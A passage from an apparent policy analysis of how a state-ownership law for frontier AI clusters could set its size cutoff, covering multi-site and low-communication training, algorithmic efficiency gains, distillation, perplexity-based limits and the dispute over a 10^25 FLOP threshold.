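A definition based on the training run is the right one for a plan like Hammond's, which would allow the largest runs only in government data centers. It excludes a huge private site that only runs models for customers, which every facility-based test would include. But it covers a harmless model that needs a very large run, and misses a dangerous one trained efficiently with less compute. It also covers much smaller clusters if they train for long enough. Ten thousand H100s would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days.

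A run is also very hard to check from outside, because a busy site may be training one model, training twenty or answering users' questions. Without access to the site's records, an agency can calculate only an upper limit on the computation used in a run. That is enough to rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP on a thousand H100s last month, but the agency can be sure of almost nothing about Colossus 2, which is the kind of site the law is meant to cover.

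### Combining the measures

A workable ownership law would probably use electricity use to find candidates and computing capacity to choose among them. A disclosure requirement like the one in S. 5054 would give the government a list of every data center above 25 megawatts, including Bitcoin mines. Inspectors would then visit the larger ones, count the chips and examine the network. The state would take ownership of a site only if the computing capacity of its chips, adjusted for number format, exceeded the cutoff. This would avoid most of the mistakes of a test based on power alone, and inspectors would have perhaps a few hundred buildings to consider instead of the whole computing industry.

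Outside estimates would be good enough for the very largest sites, because a site with fifteen times the cutoff is over it even allowing for the errors in Epoch AI's figures. Near the cutoff, the government would need exact counts. Companies would have a strong incentive to build just below it, since a cluster at 95 percent of the order's cutoff finishes a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 30 days instead of 29. An ownership law would therefore need something like the common-control clause in S. 4214, or a company could build two such clusters side by side and keep both.

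## Training runs spread over several sites

A size cutoff for individual facilities works only if frontier training has to happen at a single site. If two sites below the cutoff can train one frontier model together, private companies could still train such models even if the state owned every site above the cutoff.

Until recently, training a large model in one facility was close to a technical requirement. In ordinary training, the chips divide a batch of data among themselves, and each calculates how to change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They average these changes, called gradients, before any of them starts the next batch. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, this can happen several times a second. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) gives this constant exchange as the reason developers normally train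 large models in one data center.

The exchange is also large, because every parameter has its own gradient. At 16 bits per gradient, a model with a trillion parameters has 16 trillion bits to exchange. A business internet connection of 10 gigabits a second would take 27 minutes to carry that, and the chips would be idle for most of that time.

### Linked campuses

Large companies can solve this problem with enough fiber-optic cable. Distance adds little delay, since a signal in fiber covers 1,000 kilometers in about 5 milliseconds. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. In May 2025, Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

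Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports that Microsoft has linked them to run as one system. Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fiber for its AI network in a year, according to TechInformed. The network also reaches the company's older AI supercomputers, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, and doesn't carry ordinary cloud traffic.

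Smaller companies have started to do the same. WhiteFiber, an AI infrastructure provider, has joined two data centers 83 kilometers apart. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) gives the link's capacity as 136 terabits a second, enough to carry the trillion-parameter exchange in about an eighth of a second. Telecompaper's *DriveNets partners WhiteFiber to deploy logical AI supercluster* reports that DriveNets, the network supplier, considers the joined sites the first commercial cluster of their kind.

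The main reason to spread a training run over several sites is electricity. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*, describes Google, Cisco and Marvell working on networks that link data centers in different regions. The largest single sites already have well over 100,000 chips, so that number can't be a hard limit. But Epoch AI found that American grid operators took over 55 months to process connection requests above 200 megawatts, and several medium-sized connections can be easier to get than one huge one.

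Epoch AI also worked out how far a company could take this. It imagined a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The run would use 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about a hundred times as much as Grok 4, which Epoch AI considered the largest run at the time. The calculation goes like this:

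- Very large batches bring sharply diminishing returns, so Epoch AI assumed 1.1 billion tokens per batch. A run of 2,000 trillion tokens then needs about 1.8 million batches.
- To finish in 100 days, the sites have just under 5 seconds per batch.
- If the exchange may add at most 5 percent to that, it has to take less than a quarter of a second.
- The signal needs 24 milliseconds to cover the whole length of the network. The gradients of a model with 72 trillion parameters take up most of the remaining time, on links of 6,000 terabits a second.

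Those links would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimated that the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. The racks of chips would cost another $150 billion.

A size cutoff applied to each site could exclude the whole network. With the chips that Epoch AI assumed, the largest of the 23 sites would have about the capacity of Fairwater Atlanta, while the network would have six times the capacity of Colossus 2. A cutoff of 800,000 H100-equivalents per site would let the state take Colossus 2, Abilene and New Carlisle but none of the 23 sites.

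Epoch AI still expected companies to prefer single campuses where they could get the power. A network of sites has more points of failure, and each state has its own permits. Some future training method might also need more communication than long-distance links can carry. But Epoch AI was writing about companies that had no ownership law to avoid. A company that risks losing a $35 billion site would probably accept a training run that takes 5 percent longer.

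### When several sites count as one cluster

The obvious fix is to add linked sites together and compare the total with the cutoff, but the law then needs a rule for deciding which sites to add. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act left the same question unanswered for small nuclear plants.

Adding up everything with a common owner requires deciding who the owner is, which is difficult when several companies have different roles at a site. At Abilene, Crusoe developed the site and is the landlord, Oracle owns and supplies the chips, and OpenAI trains models on them. This arrangement is not suspicious. Epoch AI points out that utilities worry that a young AI company might go bankrupt and default on its power contract, which is probably one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger partners to build for them.

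If "owner" means the owner of the chips, the rule would combine all of Amazon's AI sites, including those that serve thousands of unrelated customers. But it would not combine two sites that a developer rented, one from Oracle and one from Microsoft, and joined with its own fiber. If "owner" means the landlord, the results are even more arbitrary, because a landlord may know almost nothing about the computing in its buildings.

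A common network is better evidence that sites can work together, but a network rule could cover most of a cloud company's data centers, as could the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. TechInformed reports that Microsoft's AI network serves OpenAI, Microsoft's own superintelligence team and the Copilot assistant. Their jobs are separate and some are inference, but the rule would count the whole network as one cluster.

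The rule could instead add up all the capacity that one developer uses, whether it owns or rents the machines. This would handle the rented cases correctly and exclude capacity used by Amazon's unrelated customers. It would still overcount, because a developer may use one site for training and another to answer its users' questions. Some sites, such as Colossus 2, also have several tenants.

Finally, the law could combine sites only when they take part in the same training run. This is the most exact test of whether they form one cluster, but the sites would count as one only while the run lasts. The law could also cover planned runs, as California's does.

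The table applies each rule to three cases. Most people would presumably want the first two to count as one cluster and the third not to.

| What the sites must share | Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, used for one model | Linked sites that one developer rents from two companies | One cloud company's linked sites with unrelated customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | One cluster | Separate | One cluster |
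| Network | One cluster | One cluster | One cluster |
| Developer (tenant) | One cluster | One cluster | Separate |
| Training run | One cluster during the run | One cluster during the run | Separate |

The developer rule works best here, but it is much easier to use for a licence than for state ownership. Suppose the cutoff was 800,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rented 500,000 from Amazon and another 500,000 from SpaceXAI. Neither company would have rented Anthropic enough to reach the cutoff, and each might not know about the other's contract. If the state took title to the machines, both companies would lose them because of their customer's decision, though they might get them back when the lease ended. A licensing agency could instead require Anthropic to get permission to use the two sites together.

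Any of these rules would need information from all three parties. The landlord knows how much power the building draws, the chip owner knows how many chips there are and who rents them, and only the developer knows for certain which sites are training the same model.

### How low-communication training works

All of the linked campuses above exchange gradients after every batch, so they need very fast links. Low-communication training lets distant groups of chips exchange data much less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It works in a cycle:

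1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for a set number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result is its update.
4. The sites average their updates.
5. They apply the average to the model they all started with. Every site takes the new model, and the cycle repeats.

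In symbols, with M sites:

**average update = (1/M) × sum over all sites of (starting parameters − site's new parameters)**

For example, if a parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites lower it to 0.90 and 0.96, their updates are reductions of 0.10 and 0.04. The simplest version of the method applies the average reduction, 0.07, and sets the parameter to 0.93. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier updates. This gives a much better model than plain averaging.

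The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the method isn't equivalent to ordinary training. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), sites in the original experiments, now three years old, could take up to 500 local steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance.

The bandwidth that each site needs, averaged over time, is roughly:

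**bandwidth = (2 × parameters × bits per parameter) / (local steps × seconds per step)**

The factor of 2 is there because each site both sends and receives. If the sites exchange every 500 local steps instead of every step, each needs 1/500 of the bandwidth. Epoch AI gives the extreme example of training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Each exchange would take about 8 days at 32 bits per parameter. Exchanging after every step would require 235,000 exchanges, which would take some 5,000 years. Exchanging every 500 steps would require only 470, which would take about 11 years. If the sites also rounded each number to 4 bits, communication would take about 16 months.

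The original DiLoCo sends everything in one burst, so its peak traffic is well above the average. A 2025 version called Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times, while the chips go on training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google, describes a version in which the sites no longer wait for each other. A central program merges the fragments from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data.

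*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), a summary of the same work, reports that in a simulation, eight data centers would need 198 gigabits a second with ordinary methods and 0.84 with the new one. The team also trained a real 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips across the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training ran about as fast as it would have in one data center, and more than 20 times as fast as ordinary training over the same links. The full paper calls the second comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth.

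The models performed about as well as ones trained in the ordinary way. A model with 5 billion parameters averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for one that the team trained in the ordinary way. The largest model in the quality comparisons had 9 billion parameters. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so the 5-billion-parameter model, which was trained on a trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than 1/3,000 of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in American bills, and the results might not hold for frontier models. However, Douillard and colleagues found that the method compared better with ordinary training as models and datasets grew.

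A rule based on network speed would not work at these speeds. Links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second are far below the thresholds of 100 gigabits in Executive Order 14110 and 300 in the Commerce Department's proposal. A threshold low enough to cover them would also cover unrelated data centers, which often have ordinary internet connections at least that fast.

Companies also have good reasons to use the method that are unrelated to the law. If each chip in a cluster of 1.2 million fails once a year on average, a chip fails about every 26 seconds, and in ordinary training one failure can stop the whole run. In the Google team's simulations, such a cluster spent 58 percent of its time on useful work with the best ordinary method and 88 percent with eight loosely connected groups. The team also mixed two generations of chips in one run, and added and removed groups partway through. The sites used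 in a training run may therefore change from week to week, making it harder to say which ones the state should own.

### The largest models trained over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that spread a training run over their own clusters and communities that train a model together over the internet. Communities have much less computing power, but their work is the best test of how little infrastructure training needs.

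*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most successful example so far, a model that anyone could help train. A blockchain (a shared public ledger) kept track of the participants. At least 70 took part over the whole run, with up to 20 contributing at any one time. Each was supposed to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips.

The participants trained separately for 20 minutes, or 30 local steps, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were working 94.5 percent of the time. They needed only 500 megabits a second of download speed and 110 of upload, about what a fast home connection provides. They sent only the largest changes, about one in 64, in a 2-bit format, and saved the rest for later rounds. This made each exchange more than 146 times smaller.

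The table compares Covenant-72B with two earlier models trained over the internet and with Llama 2, which Meta trained conventionally. The compute figures in the last three rows use the rule of thumb above. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where random guessing scores 25 percent.

| Model | Where trained | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
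| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | Data center | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B beat Llama 2 on this test with less computation, but it did worse on some others, and the two models were trained on different data. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, as Import AI's *ImportAI 449* notes. Consilience scored at the level of guessing, which shows that a large number of parameters is little evidence of a model's ability.

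Covenant-72B may not hold the record for parameter count. 0G's *DiLoCoX 107B decentralized AI training* describes a low-communication method that has handled a 107-billion-parameter model. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports an April plan to train a trillion-parameter model on the network that produced Covenant-72B. If that model used all of its parameters on every token, and saw as many tokens per parameter as Covenant-72B did, its training would take about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. This is nearly 200 times the compute used for Covenant-72B and just under the 10^26 threshold.

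The gap to the frontier is still very large. Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4. At 40 percent utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, Colossus 2 could complete Covenant-72B's training computation in seven minutes.

Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that used in frontier runs had recently grown fivefold a year. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031. But recent growth looks slower. Computation grew eightfold in the roughly 15 months between INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, or about fivefold a year. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but if that pace is right, the gap isn't closing.

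Epoch AI thinks training over the internet at frontier scale is probably technically feasible, so the main obstacle is getting enough chips. For comparison, it looked at two large networks of volunteers and small investors. Folding@home, which simulated proteins on people's home computers, at its peak was fast enough to do 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network contains about $30 billion of equipment. Bitcoin machines can't train AI models, but the same money would buy enough AI hardware for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. A network that attracted investment on that scale could reach the frontier of 2025, though Epoch AI doesn't expect that to happen this decade.

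Spreading a run also wastes some compute. With DiLoCo, going from one site to eight affects the model as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one. That is a long extrapolation, and there was almost no loss with Google's newer method when it used eight groups.

### Whether facility rules still work

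Some people conclude that rules about facilities are becoming obsolete. Epoch AI argues more carefully that decentralized projects limit which models a regulator can reach, to the extent that enforcement relies on training happening in large data centers. Covenant-72B took about half the computation at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban a training run. Eight B200s equal about 18 H100s, only slightly more than the 16 that the draft would leave unmonitored. A plan that needs to stop runs the size of Covenant-72B already has a serious problem.

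Frontier-only ownership doesn't have that problem yet, because it deliberately exempts small models. A training run over the internet would matter only at frontier scale, where the chips are very hard to overlook. To match the raw capacity of Colossus 2, a network would need about 80,000 machines like those behind Covenant-72B. By Epoch AI's extrapolation, spreading the work so thinly would waste so much computing power that the network would need about nine times as many machines, or some 13 million H100-equivalents. That is well over half of all the AI chips manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

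A community project of any size also has to recruit in public. Lidin and colleagues could count their participants from the blockchain, and so could a government. But a government couldn't easily take ownership, because the machines belong to many people, perhaps in many countries, who can leave at any time. It would probably do better to regulate the organizers or the companies that sell the chips.

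The more immediate threat to a facility rule comes from companies with several large campuses. If eight campuses lost a third of their computation to distributed training, each would need about 277,000 H100-equivalents for the group to match Colossus 2. The chips alone would draw some 230 megawatts per campus, so satellites and utilities could both detect each site. But each would be far below a cutoff of 800,000, so the government would have no right to own the campuses even though it knew where they were.

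Lowering the cutoff wouldn't help much. If the loss really grows by a factor of 1.5 for every eightfold increase in sites, a developer that doubles its sites needs only about 14 percent more computation. Each time the state halved the cutoff, it would bring many more ordinary data centers under the rule, while a determined developer could stay below the new cutoff by doubling its sites. The state would do better to keep the cutoff high and apply it to the total capacity that one developer controls.

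## Algorithmic progress and fixed size cutoffs

The cutoffs discussed so far are fixed numbers, such as 10^20 operations a second, 20 megawatts or 800,000 H100-equivalents. But the computation needed to train a model with a given ability keeps falling as researchers find better training methods. A model that only the largest clusters can train this year may be trainable on a much smaller cluster in two years. Counting all of a developer's sites together doesn't solve this problem, because the developer needs fewer chips in total.

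### The decay formula

Suppose training methods become g times as efficient every year. A capability that takes T0 FLOP today will, after t years, take:

**T(t) = T0 / g^t**

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take a ninth as much in two years, or about 1.1 × 10^25. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the model will take a thirty-sixth as much, or about 2.8 × 10^24. The table shows how many H100s could finish each run in 90 days, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization. The cost column uses the price of the original Colossus, about $35,000 per chip.

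| Yearly efficiency gain | FLOP needed after two years | H100s for a 90-day run | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 32,000 | $1.1 billion |
| 2.5-fold | 1.6 × 10^25 | 5,100 | $180 million |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | $125 million |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 | $31 million |
| Tenfold | 10^24 | 320 | $11 million |

With sixfold gains, the job would need about 220 of Nvidia's current Rubin chips. These would fill a little over three racks, which a law limited to frontier-scale clusters would not cover.

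### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers can't observe g directly, so they estimate it by comparing the compute used to train models of about equal ability from different years. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, cites older research in which better algorithms were worth a doubling of training compute every nine months, or about a 2.5-fold increase a year. The article gives the same rate for image classifiers and language models.

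One difficulty is that benchmarks wear out. Early models fail nearly every question on a test and later ones pass nearly all of them, so a single test can't compare models that are several years apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale:

**score = σ(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))**

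Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The original GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 on this scale. GPT-4o mini, a much cheaper model that OpenAI released 16 months later, has a capability of 1.66.

Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. This is higher than older estimates, probably in part because benchmark scores include the benefits of post-training, which measures based on predicting text leave out. They acknowledge that no single number captures everything a model can do. Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall capability. For a cutoff meant to contain help with biological weapons, what matters is how fast training becomes more efficient for that skill, which could be faster or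 slower than the average.

A further dispute is about scale. Some new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which one method saves a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 at 10^20. The measured rate then depends on where one measures it. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026:

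- If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, the gain is 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3-fold.
- If the company instead tries its 2026 methods at the old scale of 10^25 FLOP, it might match what the 2025 methods could do with 2.5 × 10^25. The gain is then only 2.5-fold.

Davidson guesses that rumors of tenfold yearly gains come from the first calculation. He was writing about whether AI could rapidly improve itself, but the distinction also matters for a size cutoff. Someone trying to reproduce last year's best model on a small cluster is working below last year's scale, so even the second figure may be too high. If so, g in the formula would shrink as T falls, and dangerous capabilities would reach small clusters later than one would expect from the headline rates.

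Small developers also lack some of the best methods, because the leading companies keep many of them secret. Covenant-72B, the model that volunteers trained over the internet, provides a rough check on this. It was about as good as Llama 2, which Meta had released 32 months earlier. If sixfold yearly gains had been available to everyone, the volunteers should have needed about 7 × 10^21 FLOP to match Llama 2, but they used nearly 70 times as much. Spreading the training over many sites wasted some compute, but surely not enough to explain the gap. One project is weak evidence, but it suggests that a rate of progress measured at the frontier is a poor guide to what other developers can do.

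On the other hand, past rates of algorithmic progress may underestimate future ones. OpenAI recently published figures on how well 13 of its models predict text before post-training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it had from 2022 until then. Larger training runs may explain some of the acceleration. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though he doubts it.

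### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

In December 2026, Anthropic gave the best evidence so far that the 10^26 threshold is out of date. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the company clarified that the training figure includes post-training.

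A cluster of 16,000 H100-equivalents can do 10^26 FLOP in 90 days using 8-bit arithmetic. That cluster would be 2 percent the size of New Carlisle, the Amazon site where Anthropic trains models, and less than a third of the size at which Executive Order 14110 applied. Even if a state had bought every cluster above the order's cutoff, a cluster it did not own could still have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP.

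backslashN considered this very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. Vladimir Nesov, another forum member, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 might have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that methods discovered since would bring this down to about 10^26. On his guess, the most dangerous abilities may still need more than the threshold, though not for long.

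Anthropic would also need more than 16,000 chips, because the disclosed figures are for training the models, and a company needs many more chips to test ideas and serve customers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, as saying that computing power is still an important basis for AI research. Taking the largest clusters away from companies could therefore slow the discovery of efficient methods, but it would do much less to stop people with small clusters from using methods already known.

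### Distillation

Capability can also reach smaller clusters through distillation. The developer gives a large model (the "teacher") many questions, records its answers, and trains a small model (the "student") to reproduce them. The student thus learns from these answers what it would otherwise have to learn from raw text.

Training a student model with 10 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of a teacher model's answers takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Two H100s could do that in about 90 days. If the teacher is large, producing the answers takes more computation than training on them, but that computation runs on the teacher's hardware, and the student's developer may need only an ordinary customer account to get the answers.

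The student model usually inherits much of the teacher's ability but not all of it, and somebody has to train the teacher first. If the state owned the only clusters that could do this, it could delay distillation by withholding both the teacher and its answers, but it would give up most of the teacher's commercial value.

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* lists several other ways to derive a cheaper model from an expensive one, such as storing the model's numbers less precisely or removing parts that contribute little. The think tank also notes that New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, covered distilled models until amendments in March 2026 removed that provision. A cluster law could hardly include such a provision, since distilling a model may not require a sizable cluster.

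### Why a cutoff can still identify the leaders

Better algorithms help the largest clusters too. Effective compute, which adjusts for efficiency, makes this easy to see:

**effective compute = training FLOP × efficiency relative to a base year**

Suppose the state has a cluster that can do 10^27 FLOP in a run, and the largest cluster the law allows private owners can do 10^25. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold each year, both clusters have 36 times as much effective compute after two years, and the state's still has 100 times as much as the private one. If new methods favor large runs, the state's lead grows. But the private cluster's effective compute is now 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so it can train models that it couldn't have trained when the law passed.

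Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the law. If the purpose is to keep the most powerful AI in the world under public control, a fixed cutoff can do that for many years. If it is to keep a particular ability out of private hands, a fixed cutoff only delays matters. The delay is:

**years of delay = ln(state's largest run / private limit) / ln(g)**

With a hundredfold lead, the delay is about 4.2 years if algorithms improve threefold a year and 2.6 years if they improve sixfold. With a tenfold lead, it is 25 months and 15 months, respectively. The delay has some value because the government could use it to prepare vaccines or fix software before private developers have the same capability. That would be close to the early look at future models that Hammond wanted, but the state would have to train frontier models, not merely own the machines.

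A fixed threshold also covers more models as developers spend more. The Biden administration chose 10^26 FLOP in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. The Center for Data Innovation cites an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed that level by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The threshold can therefore cover far more models than anyone intended and still miss a dangerous one trained efficiently enough to stay below it.

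### Lowering the cutoff or tying it to the largest runs

Hammond and the MAGIC proposal both expected to lower their thresholds as algorithms improved. A statute could do this on a schedule, but Congress would have to guess g, the annual rate of algorithmic progress. If Congress assumes threefold gains each year and the true rate is sixfold, the cutoff will be eight times too high after three years. If those rates are reversed, the cutoff will be eight times too low, and the state will take clusters it had no reason to own.

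An agency could adjust the cutoff as evidence comes in. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends some mechanism for updating thresholds, and would use them only as an initial filter to trigger closer scrutiny. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend its threshold, citing algorithmic efficiency as a reason, while California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. Either approach is reasonable for a law that requires only paperwork, but under an ownership law, the agency would have power over who keeps their property, based on an estimate of g that could be wrong by a factor of two.

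The alternative is to set the cutoff relative to the largest cluster in use, for example at a tenth of its size. EU law has a version of this for models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", but a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

A relative cutoff keeps the monopoly small, but it rises as the largest clusters grow. Since August 2024, the capacity of the largest site has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If that growth continued and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a private cluster just under the cutoff in two years would have almost 100 times as much effective compute as one just under it today. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, it would have nearly 390 times as much. If the concern is a fixed level of danger, a relative cutoff is therefore worse than a fixed one.

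A relative cutoff is also circular under state ownership, because once the state owns all the largest clusters, it sets the standard for everyone else. It could let companies build more by expanding its own clusters, or take more of theirs by letting its own fall behind. The law could instead measure against the largest cluster in any country, but then a foreign government would partly decide what American companies may own.

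### Capability tests and perplexity

Another fix is to test what models can do. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, develop a definition of frontier models based on the abilities that create the risks. This makes sense for a rule about releasing models, but it comes late for a rule about owning clusters, because there is no model to test until the cluster has trained one.

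A capability test is more useful for setting the cutoff. The agency could find the smallest training run that has produced a given dangerous ability and set the cutoff somewhat below it. The agency would then use an observation instead of a guess about g, but developers would have to report how much computation they used, and the agency would learn about each improvement only after somebody had made it.

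OpenAI proposed a different measure in November 2026. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. Its logarithm, also called loss, is easy to calculate:

**log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)**

If a model gives the right token a probability of one half every time, its log-perplexity is about 0.69. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued for using log-perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He expected new "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. He wanted developers to agree on limits that none would cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behavior. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a series of such limits, and developers would need adequate safeguards before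 passing each one.

Perplexity is attractive as a basis for a cutoff because it accounts for efficiency. A better pre-training method lowers it even if the developer uses no more chips. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who for this reason considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute".

Kaplan replied in the post that disclosed Anthropic's training compute. He supported sharing the data but thought perplexity was a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out post-training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures he used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index developed from Ho and colleagues' method.

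| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Low perplexity is good evidence that a model is strong, but one can't infer weakness from a high value. Kaplan also warned that a limit would be easy to game and might push companies toward smaller pre-trained models with heavier and possibly less safe post-training.

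Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Regulators could probably correct for this by measuring the error per character on a shared set of texts, which they would have to keep secret so that developers couldn't train on them.

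Kaplan's alternative combines a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. It is harder to game than a single number but also harder to write into a statute.

For ownership, though, all of these measures have the same drawback as a capability test, because they describe models and the state would be buying machines. The law could not use perplexity, for example, to decide who may own 50,000 chips. The measures fit Hammond's rule better. Developers can forecast perplexity fairly well from smaller runs, so the law could require any run that a developer expects to go below a certain perplexity to take place on a government site.

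### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

Lowering a threshold is also politically difficult, even when crossing it has much milder consequences than losing a cluster. IT之家 reports that Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and in June 2026 began recommending 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish said that the higher threshold alone could miss capable models, and that it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

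In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The next day, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates, by contrast, disliked the draft because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to block.

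Sacks has a point about startups. At $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he returned to the subject on November 30, arguing that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models and that compliance would cost small firms relatively more.

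Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened the first half of this argument. If most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold. McCandlish thought the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believed Anthropic trained more efficiently. The second half of Sacks's argument is harder to answer, but exempting developers below a minimum size would help. California applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

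Even this contested cut, from 10^26 in October 2023 to 10^25 in October 2026, would not have kept pace with algorithmic progress. It lowers the threshold by a factor of about 2.2 a year. To match threefold yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency, the threshold would have had to fall to 3.7 × 10^24 over those three years, and to match sixfold gains, to 4.6 × 10^23.

### Acquiring smaller and smaller sites

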